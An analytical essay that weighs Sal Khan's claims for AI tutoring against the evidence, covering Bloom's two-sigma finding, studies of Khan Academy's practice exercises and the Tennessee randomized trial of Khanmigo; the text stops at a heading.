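# Sal Khan's claims for AI tutoring and the evidence on Khanmigo

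## What Sal Khan predicted in 2023 and how he revised it

Khan Academy is an American nonprofit that teaches school subjects online, mostly for free. Its founder, Sal Khan, was a hedge-fund analyst when he began tutoring a cousin who had trouble with mathematics. He told Chicago Booth Review's *Should Chatbots Teach Our Children?* (2025) that he then wrote software and recorded videos for his relatives, and set up the nonprofit in 2008. By 2025 more than 170 million people had registered. The core of the service is a practice platform with exercises, videos and a record of which skills each student has mastered. Khan Academy added Khanmigo, an AI tutor, much later.

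Khanmigo began in the summer of 2022, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave Khan early access to GPT-4, months before they released ChatGPT with a weaker model. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Hess (2025), in *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?*, that a few sentences of plain English were enough to change how the model behaved. When instructed to act as a Socratic tutor and withhold answers, it replied with leading questions. Khan Academy dropped its existing plans, built prototypes that autumn and launched Khanmigo in March 2023. It kept the rule against giving answers, so a student who asks for the solution gets a question about the next step. DiCerbo counted about 68,000 student and teacher users in partner school districts in 2023–24 and more than 700,000 a year later.

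### The claim on the TED stage

In his 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, Khan said that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by giving every student on the planet a personal AI tutor and every teacher an AI assistant. To show how large the change could be, he cited Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Bloom's 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem", credited one-to-one tutoring with raising students' results by two standard deviations, or two sigma. Bloom called this a problem because no school system could pay for a tutor for each child. Khan said that Bloom had good data, that a gain of this size could make an average student exceptional, and that there was now a chance to turn the problem into a "2 sigma opportunity".

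Khan hedged his prediction and set no date. He supported it with demonstrations in which Khanmigo worked out that a student had probably forgotten the distributive property, found the error in a student's animation of two clouds, and played Jay Gatsby for a girl in India who wanted to know about the green light. A few thousand people had access to Khanmigo then. Khan reported no test scores for them, and he could hardly have had any so soon after launch. The number in his talk came entirely from Bloom, so his claim about learning depends on how reliable that number is.

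### Where two standard deviations came from

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. Researchers use it as a common unit because points on different tests aren't comparable. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, a gain of 2 SD is 200 points. If scores follow a normal distribution (the usual bell curve), a 2 SD gain lifts the median student to about the 98th percentile, and a 0.3 SD gain to about the 62nd. In a year group of 200, if the other students' scores don't change, that student would climb from 100th place to about 5th with the larger gain and about 77th with the smaller one.

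In *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, published in Education Next in spring 2024, Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas at Austin, reexamined Bloom's evidence. He found that Bloom's famous graph of three bell curves was a hand-drawn illustration whose shape was not based on data. Nearly all the empirical support came from the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke.

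Von Hippel expected weak work but found two small, well-designed experiments. Anania and Burke taught pupils in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades for three weeks, the younger ones probability and the older ones cartography. Both experiments were randomized trials, in which pupils were assigned by chance to ordinary whole-class teaching, "mastery learning" or a tutor. Random assignment means that a later difference between the groups can be credited to the programme rather than to the kind of pupil who signs up for it. On the final test, the tutored pupils scored about 2 SD higher than the whole-class group.

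But the tutored pupils also had mastery learning, in which a pupil who falls short on a unit quiz gets corrective feedback and then a second quiz. The cutoff was 80 per cent in Anania's study and 90 per cent in Burke's. The whole-class pupils did not get this extra instruction, which Burke put at about an hour a week. The third group had mastery learning in a normal class with no tutor, and finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the whole-class pupils. That leaves about 0.9 SD for tutoring, and the tutors had special training that the other instructors lacked.

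Anania and Burke also chose topics the pupils had never met and tested exactly what they had taught, which makes large gains easier to get. Von Hippel cites a 1982 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik, in which tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on broad standardized ones. The 0.9 SD left over in Bloom's evidence looks ordinary for narrow tests. Anania's and Burke's tutors also replaced the class, whereas Khanmigo accompanies exercises that a student does on top of normal lessons.

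Researchers reject 2 SD as a benchmark mainly because of modern trials of human tutoring. In 2020 Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled randomized studies of tutoring and found an average effect of 0.37 SD, enough to move a median student to about the 64th percentile. None of the 96 studies they reviewed reached 2 SD. The average in the 1982 review was nearly the same, at 0.33 SD. Von Hippel estimates that an intensive, well-run programme typically raises scores on a broad test by about a third of an SD.

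That is still a large effect. Most educational interventions produce 0.1 SD or less, according to a review by Matthew Kraft of Brown University. Saga Education, which gave pairs of Chicago high-school students a trained tutor for 45 minutes a day, raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD and cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year. School districts pay around $15 a year for a student's access to Khanmigo, so an AI tutor with a third of Saga's effect would be a bargain. But the TED talk's target was wrong before anyone had tested Khanmigo, because even a tutor as good as a typical human one would deliver less than a fifth of the gain the talk predicted.

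### The book and the broadcast

Khan repeated the argument in his book *Brave New Words*, published in May 2024. He again used Bloom's 2 SD finding to support Khanmigo, as eCampus News (2024) noted in a favorable review. The Hedgehog Review (2025), which was much more critical, quoted Khan agreeing with Brockman that language models would be the greatest benefit to education in history.

Khan's book offers little evidence of measured gains. *AI Tutors* (Bailey and Warner, 2025) contains one essay for Khan's vision and one against it. John Warner, the sceptic, pointed out that the first version of Khanmigo appeared only 14 months before Khan's book, which left no time, after writing, editing and printing, to collect data on how students used it. John Bailey, who took Khan's side, argued mainly from what the models could do and how fast they were improving. Both may be right, because a model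 can be capable of excellent tutoring even if no students learn from it.

Warner's stronger criticism was about student engagement. Teaching machines work out what a student knows, choose the next task, get the student to do it, and measure again. Warner thought getting the student to do the task was the hardest step, and the one where earlier machines had failed. Warner cited the head of IBM's tutoring project, which IBM gave up in 2017 after five years, as saying that his team had missed the importance of engagement. Warner wrote that Khan's book contained no evidence that Khanmigo had solved the engagement problem, and two years later Khan said much the same about Khanmigo.

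In December 2024 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported on Khanmigo from Hobart High School in Indiana, an early adopter. The companion article, CBS News' *Sal Khan wants an AI tutor for every student*, reported that Khanmigo was in 266 school districts. Students called it positive and reassuring, and useful when they felt awkward about asking questions in class. A chemistry teacher used it to produce, in minutes, a four-day lesson plan that would have taken her a week. The article gives no learning results. Audrey Watters, a historian of education technology, complained in Second Breakfast's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* that the interviewer never pressed Khan on what he had learned since the programme first featured his work a decade earlier.

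Some of Khan's other forecasts were specific enough to check. Dan Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, recalls Khan's prediction that AI tools would remove 90 per cent of teachers' administrative work by the end of 2024, a deadline Khan later moved to 2034. Meyer is a long-standing critic and works for Amplify, a curriculum company, so he is not neutral.

### The revisions

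Khan Academy retreated from the prediction gradually, starting well before the headlines. In July 2025 DiCerbo told Hess that many students contributed little more to the conversation than "I don't know" or "Bro, IDK", and that students who make no effort have no reason to learn from it. In August Khan told Chicago Booth Review that perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of students are motivated enough to run with such a tool alone, while most need accountability and other people. In October, *A Conversation with Sal Khan* (Carlson, 2025) put the share who could see how to get a lot out of Khanmigo at 20 per cent and described AI as not "a panacea by itself". The percentages look like offhand estimates, but Khan was now describing a tutor that would work for a minority of students, with teachers needed to bring in the rest.

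In *Sal Khan*, an episode of College Board's podcast *The Education Equation with Jeremy Singer* released on 2 February 2026, Khan said that two years earlier he had been "guilty of probably over indexing on the ai". He explained that he had expected each generation of models to improve on the last as sharply as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, but that progress had been slower. He also said that it all comes back to engagement, and that AI by itself is not a silver bullet, "at least not yet".

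If weak models were the obstacle, better models should remove it, and Khan's 2023 prediction should come true later than he expected. But if students don't want to be tutored by software, they may not use a better tutor any more than they use the current one.

By April 2026 Khan was leaning towards the second. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told Matt Barnum of the education news site Chalkbeat, in an interview the Miami Herald reprinted as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. "They just didn't use it much." He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which most won't do. He now saw AI as part of the solution, but thought "investing in the human systems" would make the biggest difference. DiCerbo had hoped AI would adapt teaching to each student's needs and interests,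 but said this had not happened. "So far, I am not seeing the revolution in education," she told Barnum. She said this was partly because a chatbot can respond only to what students ask, and students are not good at asking.

Barnum also went back to Hobart, where a teacher and the superintendent gave different accounts of Khanmigo, neither offering test results. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher, tried it when it first arrived and liked its encouraging tone, but her students were frustrated that it sometimes made mistakes and still wouldn't give them the answer. She has stopped using it in class and says administrators at her school are keener on it than teachers are. Peggy Buffington, the superintendent, said students had needed time to learn how to ask it questions and had become much better at it. She likes that students can use it for homework at home without simply being given the answer,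 and prefers it to the commercial chatbots they would otherwise use. Their views differ partly because Buffington is comparing Khanmigo with ChatGPT, while Musall is judging whether it helps students who are lost in geometry.

Critics treated the interview as an obituary for AI tutoring, in Meyer's case literally. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, a note on Khan Academy's blog, Khan denied having said that AI tutoring had failed. By his account, he had said that the first version "did not change student learning as much as many of us hoped". He is right that the quotations in Chalkbeat do not contain the word "failed", but they are mostly about use. The note's milder wording about learning leaves open whether the first version changed it a little or not at all. Khan attributed the problem to the tutor waiting for students to ask, which a redesign for 2026 was meant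 to fix.

### Whether Khan ever claimed a measured gain

Khan did not state a measured learning gain from Khanmigo itself in any of these talks, interviews and notes. He came closest when Carlson asked whether he was studying the efficiencies that districts achieved with the AI tutor. Khan replied that students who reach a certain level of engagement grow 30, 40 or 50 percent more than expected. On the College Board podcast, he credited the same range to personalized practice and dated the studies behind it to several years before Khanmigo existed, though a reader could easily take his answer to Carlson for a Khanmigo result. DiCerbo was more careful, telling Hess outright that the efficacy research predated generative AI. Khan's only claim to Carlson about Khanmigo's own effect was that he suspected it was reducing the number of students in Newark, New Jersey, who had to repeat failed courses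 for credit.

Khan later emphasized a result of 0.14 SD in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That result also applies to Khan Academy as a whole, with Khanmigo available alongside the exercises.

In his note after the Chalkbeat interview, Khan again fails to separate the effects of Khan Academy's exercises from those of Khanmigo. He begins by saying that "decades of independent data" show Khan Academy works, though the nonprofit was founded only in 2008. He then reports that Newark students who used Khan Academy made gains on state mathematics tests, and presents this as proof of what good content, teachers and "thoughtful AI" can do together. Newark's schools had the exercises, committed leadership and Khanmigo at the same time, so a rise in their scores cannot show what the tutor added.

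## What Khan Academy has published on its practice exercises and on Khanmigo

On the College Board podcast, Khan based his range of 30, 40 or 50 per cent on "50 plus" efficacy studies, some of them randomized, and said that 60 minutes of practice a week over a school year was enough to reach it. In *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, a post on Khan Academy's blog, Grimaldi lists 14 entries as the best evidence. Five are randomized trials, five are quasi-experiments (which compare groups that were not randomly assigned and try to correct for the differences) and four are correlational. He describes none of the 14 as a test of Khanmigo.

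### What the percentages measure

The percentages most likely come from studies of MAP Accelerator, a version of the practice platform that Khan Academy developed with NWEA, which makes the MAP test. Students take MAP several times a year, and MAP Accelerator uses their autumn scores to choose their exercises. NWEA also publishes how many points a typical student gains between autumn and spring, and Khan Academy reports how far its users' gains exceeded that norm.

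Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* (2023) reports that students who practised for at least 30 minutes a week in 2021–22 beat their projected gains in math by 26 to 38 per cent, depending on grade. The range a year earlier was 9 to 43 per cent, and Khan Academy's *Students achieve better-than-projected gains in math* put the average for that year at 19 per cent. No grade reached 50 per cent in either year. The 60-minute figure may come from the same research, since a Fordham Institute review, *Accelerating math achievement through customized practice*, reports that the heaviest users in 2020–21 averaged about three 20-minute sessions a week.

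A gain sounds bigger as a percentage of expected growth than it does in SD. An average fourth-grader gains 13 points in mathematics between autumn and spring, according to NWEA's *MAP Growth 2025 norms quick reference* (2025), so a student who beats the norm by 30 per cent gains about 17. In Alaska the SD of fourth-graders' scores is 16.2 points, according to Alaska DEED's *Grade Report* (2025), so the extra 4 points are worth about 0.24 SD, enough to move a median student to about the 59th percentile. The percentage exaggerates the gain even more where students normally improve little. NWEA's norm for eighth-grade reading is a gain of 2 points, so a student who beats it by 30 per cent gains just over half a point more than the norm.

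A quarter of a standard deviation would still be a very good result for an hour of practice a week, if the practice caused it. The percentages don't show whether it did, because they compare keen users with a national norm from before the pandemic.

### The 99 districts and the "5 percent problem"

The 19 per cent figure comes from *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, which covered 181,359 students in grades 3 to 8, in 99 districts, during 2020–21. Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill, who all worked for Khan Academy, compared students who practised for at least 30 minutes a week with students who practised for less than 15, most of whom hardly used the platform (their median was 1.7 hours in the whole year). Growth in mathematics was 0.26 SD higher in the group that practised more.

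The 0.26 is in standard deviations (SDs) of growth, which are smaller than SDs of test scores, so it isn't comparable with the tutoring effects that Bloom's critics cite. For a fourth-grader, one SD of growth is about 8 points, half the SD of test scores, so the result is about 0.13 SD of test scores.

Students who practised more also grew faster in reading, which mathematics exercises shouldn't affect. Something else, perhaps motivation or helpful parents, was raising their scores. Grimaldi and colleagues subtracted the reading advantage from the mathematics advantage, which left 0.26. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that helps a student in every subject, but they acknowledge that it can't remove an influence specific to mathematics, such as a better mathematics teacher.

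Only 8,587 students, or 4.7 per cent, reached the recommended 30 minutes. Laurence Holt, an adviser at the XQ Institute, wrote about this problem in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). He found that studies of three rival programmes, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, also reported gains for students who used the product as recommended, and that similarly few students did. He compared this to a drug that 95 out of 100 patients don't take as prescribed. Holt suspected that the few who practise this much might do as well with pencil and paper. Even if the software does work for them, the other students get little or nothing from it.

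Holt also worried that heavy users tend to be better off, as they were in a study of another programme, Zearn, in Washington, DC. But about 56 per cent of Khan Academy's heavy users attended high-poverty schools, compared with 52 per cent of the whole sample. Teacher, school and district accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in practice time, which makes it less likely that the gains came from students' own motivation and more likely that they came from keen teachers.

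Khan Academy later called this kind of comparison "only weak causal evidence". For *Elevating Math Scores*, it also compared 102,446 students with themselves a year earlier and found that growth rose by 0.018 SD (again, the SD of growth) for each extra hour of practice. It projected a gain of 0.33 SD for a student who added 18 hours. Fewer than 1 per cent of students added that much, and the average increase was 1.1 hours.

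### Whether the PNAS study answers Holt

The best reply to Holt is *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in January 2026. Eames, Brunskill, Yamkovenko and colleagues (2026) followed more than 200,000 students over three years. Two of the five authors work for Khan Academy, and a third, Emma Brunskill of Stanford, sits on its research advisory board, according to Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026). This is probably the study that Khan called "even a little bit better than an RCT" (randomized controlled trial) on the podcast a month later.

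Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that the researchers used the average practice time of a student's classmates instead of the student's own, because one student's motivation hardly affects that average. They then compared the same students and teachers across years, so that lasting differences in ability or teaching style cancelled out. This let them test whether scores rose in years when a class practised more.

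A class that practised on Khan Academy for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, scored slightly higher than it would have with no practice. The gain was 0.031 SD, enough to move a median student from the 50th percentile to the 51st, and works out to 0.0047 SD per hour. Gains rose roughly in a straight line with practice, so the projected gain at the recommended 30 minutes a week is 0.085 SD. Brunskill had expected practice to have no effect below some minimum amount, but there was no such minimum.

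So Holt's 95 per cent do benefit somewhat, and individual motivation can't explain much of the gain. The two studies' results are also similar when expressed in the same units. The heavy users in the 99 districts practised for about an hour a week over 24 weeks. At 0.0047 SD an hour, that predicts a gain of about 0.11 SD, close to the 0.13 SD above. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that the 0.26 was misleading mainly because of its units and because such heavy use is rare, and less because the heavy users were exceptional students.

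The method can't rule out other changes that happen in the same year as an increase in practice. Yamkovenko reports that practice time tended to rise and fall together among teachers in the same school, which he takes as a sign that the changes came from school policy and not individual teachers' efforts. But a school-wide push on mathematics would produce the same pattern. It also wouldn't affect reading scores, so the study's other main check, which found no link between mathematics practice and reading, might not detect it. Khan's "better than an RCT" is partly fair, because trials often come with extra training and enthusiastic administrators that ordinary schools lack, but a trial is still better at showing what caused a gain.

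Holt's complaint about use still holds, since students averaged only about six hours a year. Many people who hear the figure ask Brunskill whether she means per week. Higher achievers gained most, partly because they practised longer and got through more skills. The benefits were more equal when the researchers counted skills mastered instead of hours, so Brunskill advises teachers to track progress rather than time.

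### Trials in which adults made students practise

Philip Oreopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the PNAS study, has also tested the practice platform in randomized trials. In one, with nearly 11,000 students in grades 3 to 8, coaches helped teachers set goals, plan weekly assignments and spot students who were falling behind, according to J-PAL, a research network. Grimaldi lists gains of 0.12 to 0.22 SD for the programme, and Khan Academy calls the effect "Meaningful, Positive" in the headline on its *Research* page.

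The Overdeck Family Foundation, which helped to fund the work, summarizes the year-long trial in Arlington quite differently, reporting no effect on mathematics achievement across the full sample. Students in grades 3 to 6 gained about 0.12 SD, while those in grades 7 and 8 gained nothing and may have lost a little. The researchers attribute this to most of the older students practising too little, because gains were more likely among students who practised for at least 50 minutes a week. That is plausible, but students were not randomly assigned to practise for 50 minutes, so the explanation brings back the selection problem that the trial was meant to avoid.

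*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports the largest effect, from schools in India. All the schools had Khan Academy, but some also got a staff member in the computer room who made sure that students used it. This raised practice from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week and mathematics scores by almost half an SD over 31 weeks. Khan cites the result as 0.45 SD, which measures the effect of adding the staff member.

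The students in those schools practised for about 21 more hours than the comparison group. If practice alone explained the gain, each hour would account for about 0.02 SD, more than four times the PNAS estimate. The supervisors may have made each hour more productive, or the schools may have had more to gain than American ones. Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that the main constraint is organization, not technology or content.

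### Newark

In the 13 schools of Newark's North Ward, more than 70 per cent of students averaged at least 30 minutes of practice a week in 2023–24, up from about half the year before. Khan Academy's *Newark Study White Paper* (2025) compares about 5,200 students with themselves over three years. Each extra hour of practice was associated with a gain of 0.006 SD on the state mathematics test, close to the PNAS figure, which came from a different test. Thirty more minutes of practice a week was associated with a gain of about 0.10 SD, and 60 more skills in a year with a gain of 0.19 SD.

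In *Khan Academy Improves State Test Scores*, Yamkovenko equates the 60 skills with six extra points and calls that close to triple the average yearly gain in New Jersey. This is another ratio that looks large because the baseline is small, since the average gain is about two points on a scale that runs from 650 to 850. The district's average practice time rose from 20 to 26 hours, which at the study's own rate corresponds to a gain of less than 0.04 SD.

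In the white paper, next year's practice time did not predict this year's scores. This is reassuring, because it might have done so if improving students were simply the ones who went on to practise more. It is less clear why the weakest students gained most per hour in Newark, whereas stronger students gained most in the PNAS study. Khan Academy's researchers thought the Newark schools were probably also giving the weakest students individual tutoring. The white paper measures hours and skills and never mentions Khanmigo, so it does not support Khan's use of Newark as evidence for "thoughtful AI".

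### Khanmigo's pilot, its users and its redesign

There is far less evidence on Khanmigo. In *Estudia Khanmigo*, a report hosted by the education nonprofit Digital Promise, Rodríguez-Martínez, Méndez Iguartúa and colleagues (2024) describe a pilot in two public schools in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in 2023–24. They measured motivation rather than achievement because the project was small and short. They asked students 14 questions about their attitudes to mathematics, first in the autumn, before students had seen Khanmigo, and again in the spring. A total of 166 students answered both times. On a five-point scale, interest fell by 0.25, the importance students attached to mathematics by 0.33 and their confidence by 0.12.

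Khanmigo may not have caused the decline. The pilot had no control group, and enthusiasm for school tends to fade over the year. The education department's wi-fi blocked Khan Academy throughout the pilot, and building work closed more than half of one school. The researchers found no relation between how much a student used Khanmigo and the change in that student's motivation, and 71 of the 166 students did not use it during the nine weeks when the researchers tracked conversations.

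The interviews, with 13 students and 3 teachers, were much more positive. One girl raised her geometry grade from a C to an A and gave Khanmigo part of the credit. The report concludes that Khanmigo shows a lot of promise for motivation and confidence, but its survey does not support that conclusion. Its observations about which students wanted the tutor are more useful. Strong students found it slow because it explained the first step when they wanted to check a calculation. Students who disliked mathematics seldom opened it. The students who wanted it were a middle group who were confused by the material and curious enough to ask about it.

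Two years later, in spring 2026, Khan Academy's blog post *Learning in the Open* reported that only around 15 per cent of students with access to Khanmigo "engage with it". Khan had called it a "non-event" for many students. The post doesn't define "engage", so one chat a year might count, though some readers have taken the word to mean regular use. The post also reported an average of 269,000 interactions on a weekday.

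The same post described a redesign of Khanmigo that Khan Academy was piloting in selected districts and planned to give all its partner districts in summer 2026. The new version is more visible during exercises, guides students through assignments and offers help when they seem to need it, without waiting for a question. It behaves differently before and after a student attempts a problem, and it can suggest reviewing an earlier skill first. Khan Academy said some of the changes were already working well and others weren't, but gave no figures for use in the pilot districts.

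### The product tests

Khan Academy's *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* reports on about 20 tests of smaller changes, run between October 2025 and April 2026 and covering more than 15 million tutoring conversations. These were A/B tests, in which users are normally assigned at random to either the existing product or an altered version. The main measure of learning was next-item correctness, which is whether a student who has just had tutoring solves the next problem on the same skill, in the same session, without help from Khanmigo.

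For each test, software calculates the altered version's "chance to win", the probability that it is better than the existing one. Khan Academy adopts a change if that probability exceeds 0.95 and the other measures it monitors, such as the rate of mathematical errors and how often Khanmigo gives away the answer, do not get worse.

Two changes to Khanmigo improved next-item correctness in Khan Academy's tests. Giving Khanmigo a record of which recent problems the student had got right and wrong raised it by 3.4 per cent, with a 97.5 per cent chance that the improvement was real. Pointing out earlier skills the student hadn't mastered, and offering a short review, raised it by 2.7 per cent, with a 98.5 per cent chance. Other changes made Khanmigo faster, in one case by three seconds per reply. Khan Academy also reported that adding examples of different problem types to Khanmigo's instructions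 had no effect.

The 0.95 rule tests whether a change helps, not how much. With 608,000 conversations in one test and 1.36 million in the other, quite small improvements can pass. On the simplest version of the calculation, a change that does nothing will still pass by luck about one time in 20, which matters when a company runs about 20 tests. Luck is unlikely to explain both successes, but when a company singles out the changes that passed, their measured gains tend to be somewhat too high.

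Khan Academy's announcement opens with a "six-percentage-point improvement". This figure appears to be the sum of the gains from the two changes, 3.4 and 2.7 points. No single test in the announcement produced a six-point gain, and it reports no test of the two changes together. Adding the gains is reasonable if the second came on top of the first. But both changes give Khanmigo information about what a student is struggling with, so their benefits may overlap.

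It is also unclear whether the 3.4 and 2.7 are percentage points, because Khan Academy wrote them as plain percentages in the announcement and did not give the starting rate. If 60 per cent of students were already getting the next problem right, a relative improvement of 6.1 per cent would be less than four percentage points. Khan Academy promised the full results in a paper for the 2026 conference on AI in education.

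Even if the six-point gain is real, it applies only to students who open a chat. In its announcement, Khan Academy multiplies the gain across "millions of practice sessions per day", but Khanmigo has 269,000 interactions on a typical weekday, and most students with access don't engage with it. Next-item correctness is also a very short-term measure. A student can copy a method from one problem to the next and forget it within days, and Khan Academy did not report whether the gains lasted or showed up on an outside test such as MAP. Every test compared one version of Khanmigo with another, so the results can't show whether students would have done just as well with the hints and videos that Khan Academy already had.

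## The Tennessee school trial of Khanmigo and Khan's reading of it

In August 2026, more than three years after Khanmigo's launch, two outside researchers reported in *One Click Away* on a randomized trial comparing students with and without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) believe the trial is the largest and longest experiment so far with AI tutoring in public schools. Philip Oreopoulos also ran the coaching and India trials of the practice platform. Khan Academy supplied data and technical guidance, and foundations and Canadian research councils funded the work.

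### How the trial worked

Hamilton County Schools in Tennessee gives middle-school students who are behind in mathematics an extra session of 25 to 40 minutes a day, in groups of about four to eight. In each of 18 schools, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades (6 to 8). For two school years, 2024–25 and 2025–26, students in those grades spent the sessions practising on Khan Academy, where they could open Khanmigo with one click beside every exercise. The other grades continued as before. Because the trial compared grades within the same school, differences between schools can't explain the result.

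The 18 schools had 53 such grades, or "clusters", of which 28 got Khan Academy. The analysis uses 6,902 student-terms. Each is one student's MAP scores at the start and end of one term, so a student present for all five terms counts five times. The student-terms provide less information than 6,902 independent observations would, because students in the same grade share teachers and timetables, and the trial randomized only 53 clusters.

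In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison group's sessions included practice software such as Waggle, IXL or Zearn, and in 4 of those schools the sessions consisted entirely of such software. Attendance was 94 per cent in both groups. The trial therefore measures the effect of replacing other remedial work with Khan Academy and Khanmigo, without adding teaching time.

Students who caught up left the sessions, and by the last term 40 per cent of the sample had left. Oreopoulos and Low still included them in the main result, which is an intent-to-treat effect, the average difference between students assigned to the programme and those not assigned, whether or not they were still taking part.

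### A small gain, mostly in the second year

Students in the Khan Academy grades gained 1.26 national percentile ranks more per term than the comparison group. The effect over a school year was 0.020 SD in Year 1, 0.084 SD in Year 2, and 0.062 SD with both years combined. The students started about two-thirds of an SD below the average for their grade, near the 25th percentile. The Year 2 gain would move such a student to about the 28th percentile.

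Chance could still account for this. The standard calculation gives the per-term estimate a p-value of 0.039, so a programme with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. Because that calculation can understate the uncertainty with so few clusters, Oreopoulos and Low also ran a bootstrap, a simulation that makes fewer assumptions, and got 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Of the two years, only Year 2 shows a statistically significant effect on its own. But the difference between the years could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61), so it is plausible but unproven that the programme improved as schools got used to it.

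The trial was also small for an effect of this size. In *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) put the smallest effect they could reliably detect at 3.83 percentile points, three times the effect they found. That figure comes from their analysis plan, dated 13 May 2026, when data from four of the five terms were available. The final estimate was more precise than the plan assumed, but small trials that detect small effects tend to overestimate them.

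On the other hand, no single school drives the result, since leaving out each one in turn gives estimates between 1.06 and 1.61 percentile ranks. Students who joined in the first term gained 0.058 SD per term, compared with 0.040 for the full sample. The researchers dropped one school because its staff had moved students between grades. Including it, with a reconstruction of where each student belonged, barely changes the estimate. They dropped another school from both years because it had no working remedial programme, though their plan had excluded only its second year. They disclose this change but don't show the estimate without it, which would be useful because the p-value is so close to the cutoff. A small positive effect is still the most likely reading.

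The plan made the MAP percentile rank the single primary outcome and added Tennessee's annual state test as a "co-primary" one, to serve as an outside check. Khan Academy uses students' MAP scores, not their state test scores, to choose their exercises, so the practice might suit MAP unusually well. The state results weren't ready in August, and in early October 2026 the download page for *One Click Away* still offered only the August version.

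### Whether Khanmigo added anything to the practice

Students assigned to the programme practised for an average of 5.7 hours in Year 1 and 10.8 hours in Year 2. The PNAS study of Khan Academy without AI found a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour on the same test, rising to 0.0086 in classes where students mastered more skills per hour of practice. Multiplying these rates by the hours gives the expected gain from practice without AI.

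| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of practice per assigned student | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| Gain predicted from practice alone | 0.03 to 0.05 SD | 0.05 to 0.09 SD |
| Gain found (intent-to-treat) | 0.020 SD | 0.084 SD |
| 95 per cent margin of error | −0.05 to 0.09 SD | 0.00 to 0.16 SD |

The Year 2 gain is within the range that practice alone would produce, and the Year 1 gain is slightly below it, so Khanmigo isn't needed to explain either.

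That does not show that Khanmigo did nothing. If practice was worth 0.05 SD in Year 2, the margin of error is wide enough that Khanmigo could have added 0.1 SD or set students back a little. The PNAS study also found smaller gains per hour for weaker students, so the bottom of the predicted range may be the fairer benchmark. That would leave about 0.03 SD unexplained, which could be due to Khanmigo, the supervision in the sessions or luck.

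A third group that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off would have separated the tutor's effect from that of the rest of the programme. Oreopoulos's registration of the trial, *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), states that every student in the programme would get Khanmigo, in order "to maximize power for estimating the full program". This was reasonable, since splitting the assigned grades in two would have made an already small trial less precise. But it means the two groups differed at once in the exercises, in how students were matched to them, and in the tutor. Practice time had varied widely in Oreopoulos's earlier coaching trial, and according to the registration, he expected Khanmigo to get students practising more.

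Oreopoulos and Low also looked for signs of a tutoring effect among the students who had Khanmigo. Students who mastered more skills improved more, by 0.015 SD for each extra skill per week. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo also improved slightly more, but this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for mastered skills. I would not read much into that, because a good tutor helps students master skills, and controlling for mastered skills would hide that benefit.

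### How students used the tutor

A stronger reason to doubt that Khanmigo contributed much is that students seldom talked to it. For Year 2, the researchers matched messages to exercise records for 563 students in 16 schools. Of these, 96 per cent messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. (A session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.) When students messaged Khanmigo after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

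Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The largest group, 39.4 per cent, were unexplained answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number alone. Another 24.2 per cent were clicks on ready-made prompts like "Help me check my answer", and 12.6 per cent were minimal replies such as "idk" or demands for the solution. The remaining 9.3 per cent were off topic, including requests for raps, jokes and an essay on the history of pizza.

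Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that the bare answers are hard to interpret, because a tutor that asks questions invites short answers. If they count as genuine participation, more than half of the messages were about mathematics. Even so, students started few conversations, and in a typical week about half of those who practised didn't open a chat.

On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that the chat opened by itself shortly after the page loaded, which accidentally tested whether the extra click had been putting students off. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo, after mistakes or otherwise, or in how much they wrote. This was a before-and-after comparison, and an open chat window is a much weaker nudge than a tutor that responds to a particular mistake. But the result is some evidence against the idea that students ignored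 Khanmigo because it was hidden.

Oreopoulos attributed the problem to how students choose to use the technology. He told Chalkbeat in August that it is "ready to go" for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

Some press accounts went further than the evidence. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reported that the tutor "didn't add anything", which the trial couldn't establish. She also wrote that students largely stopped using Khanmigo once it refused to give them answers. The Year 2 records don't show such a decline. Students still in the sessions averaged about 2.6 chats a week in both autumn and spring, though they practised for longer in the spring. LA School Report wrote that students gained about as much as they would have without the programme. Students in the programme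 actually gained more than the comparison group, and their gains were similar to earlier results for Khan Academy practice without AI.

### Where Khan's 0.14 comes from

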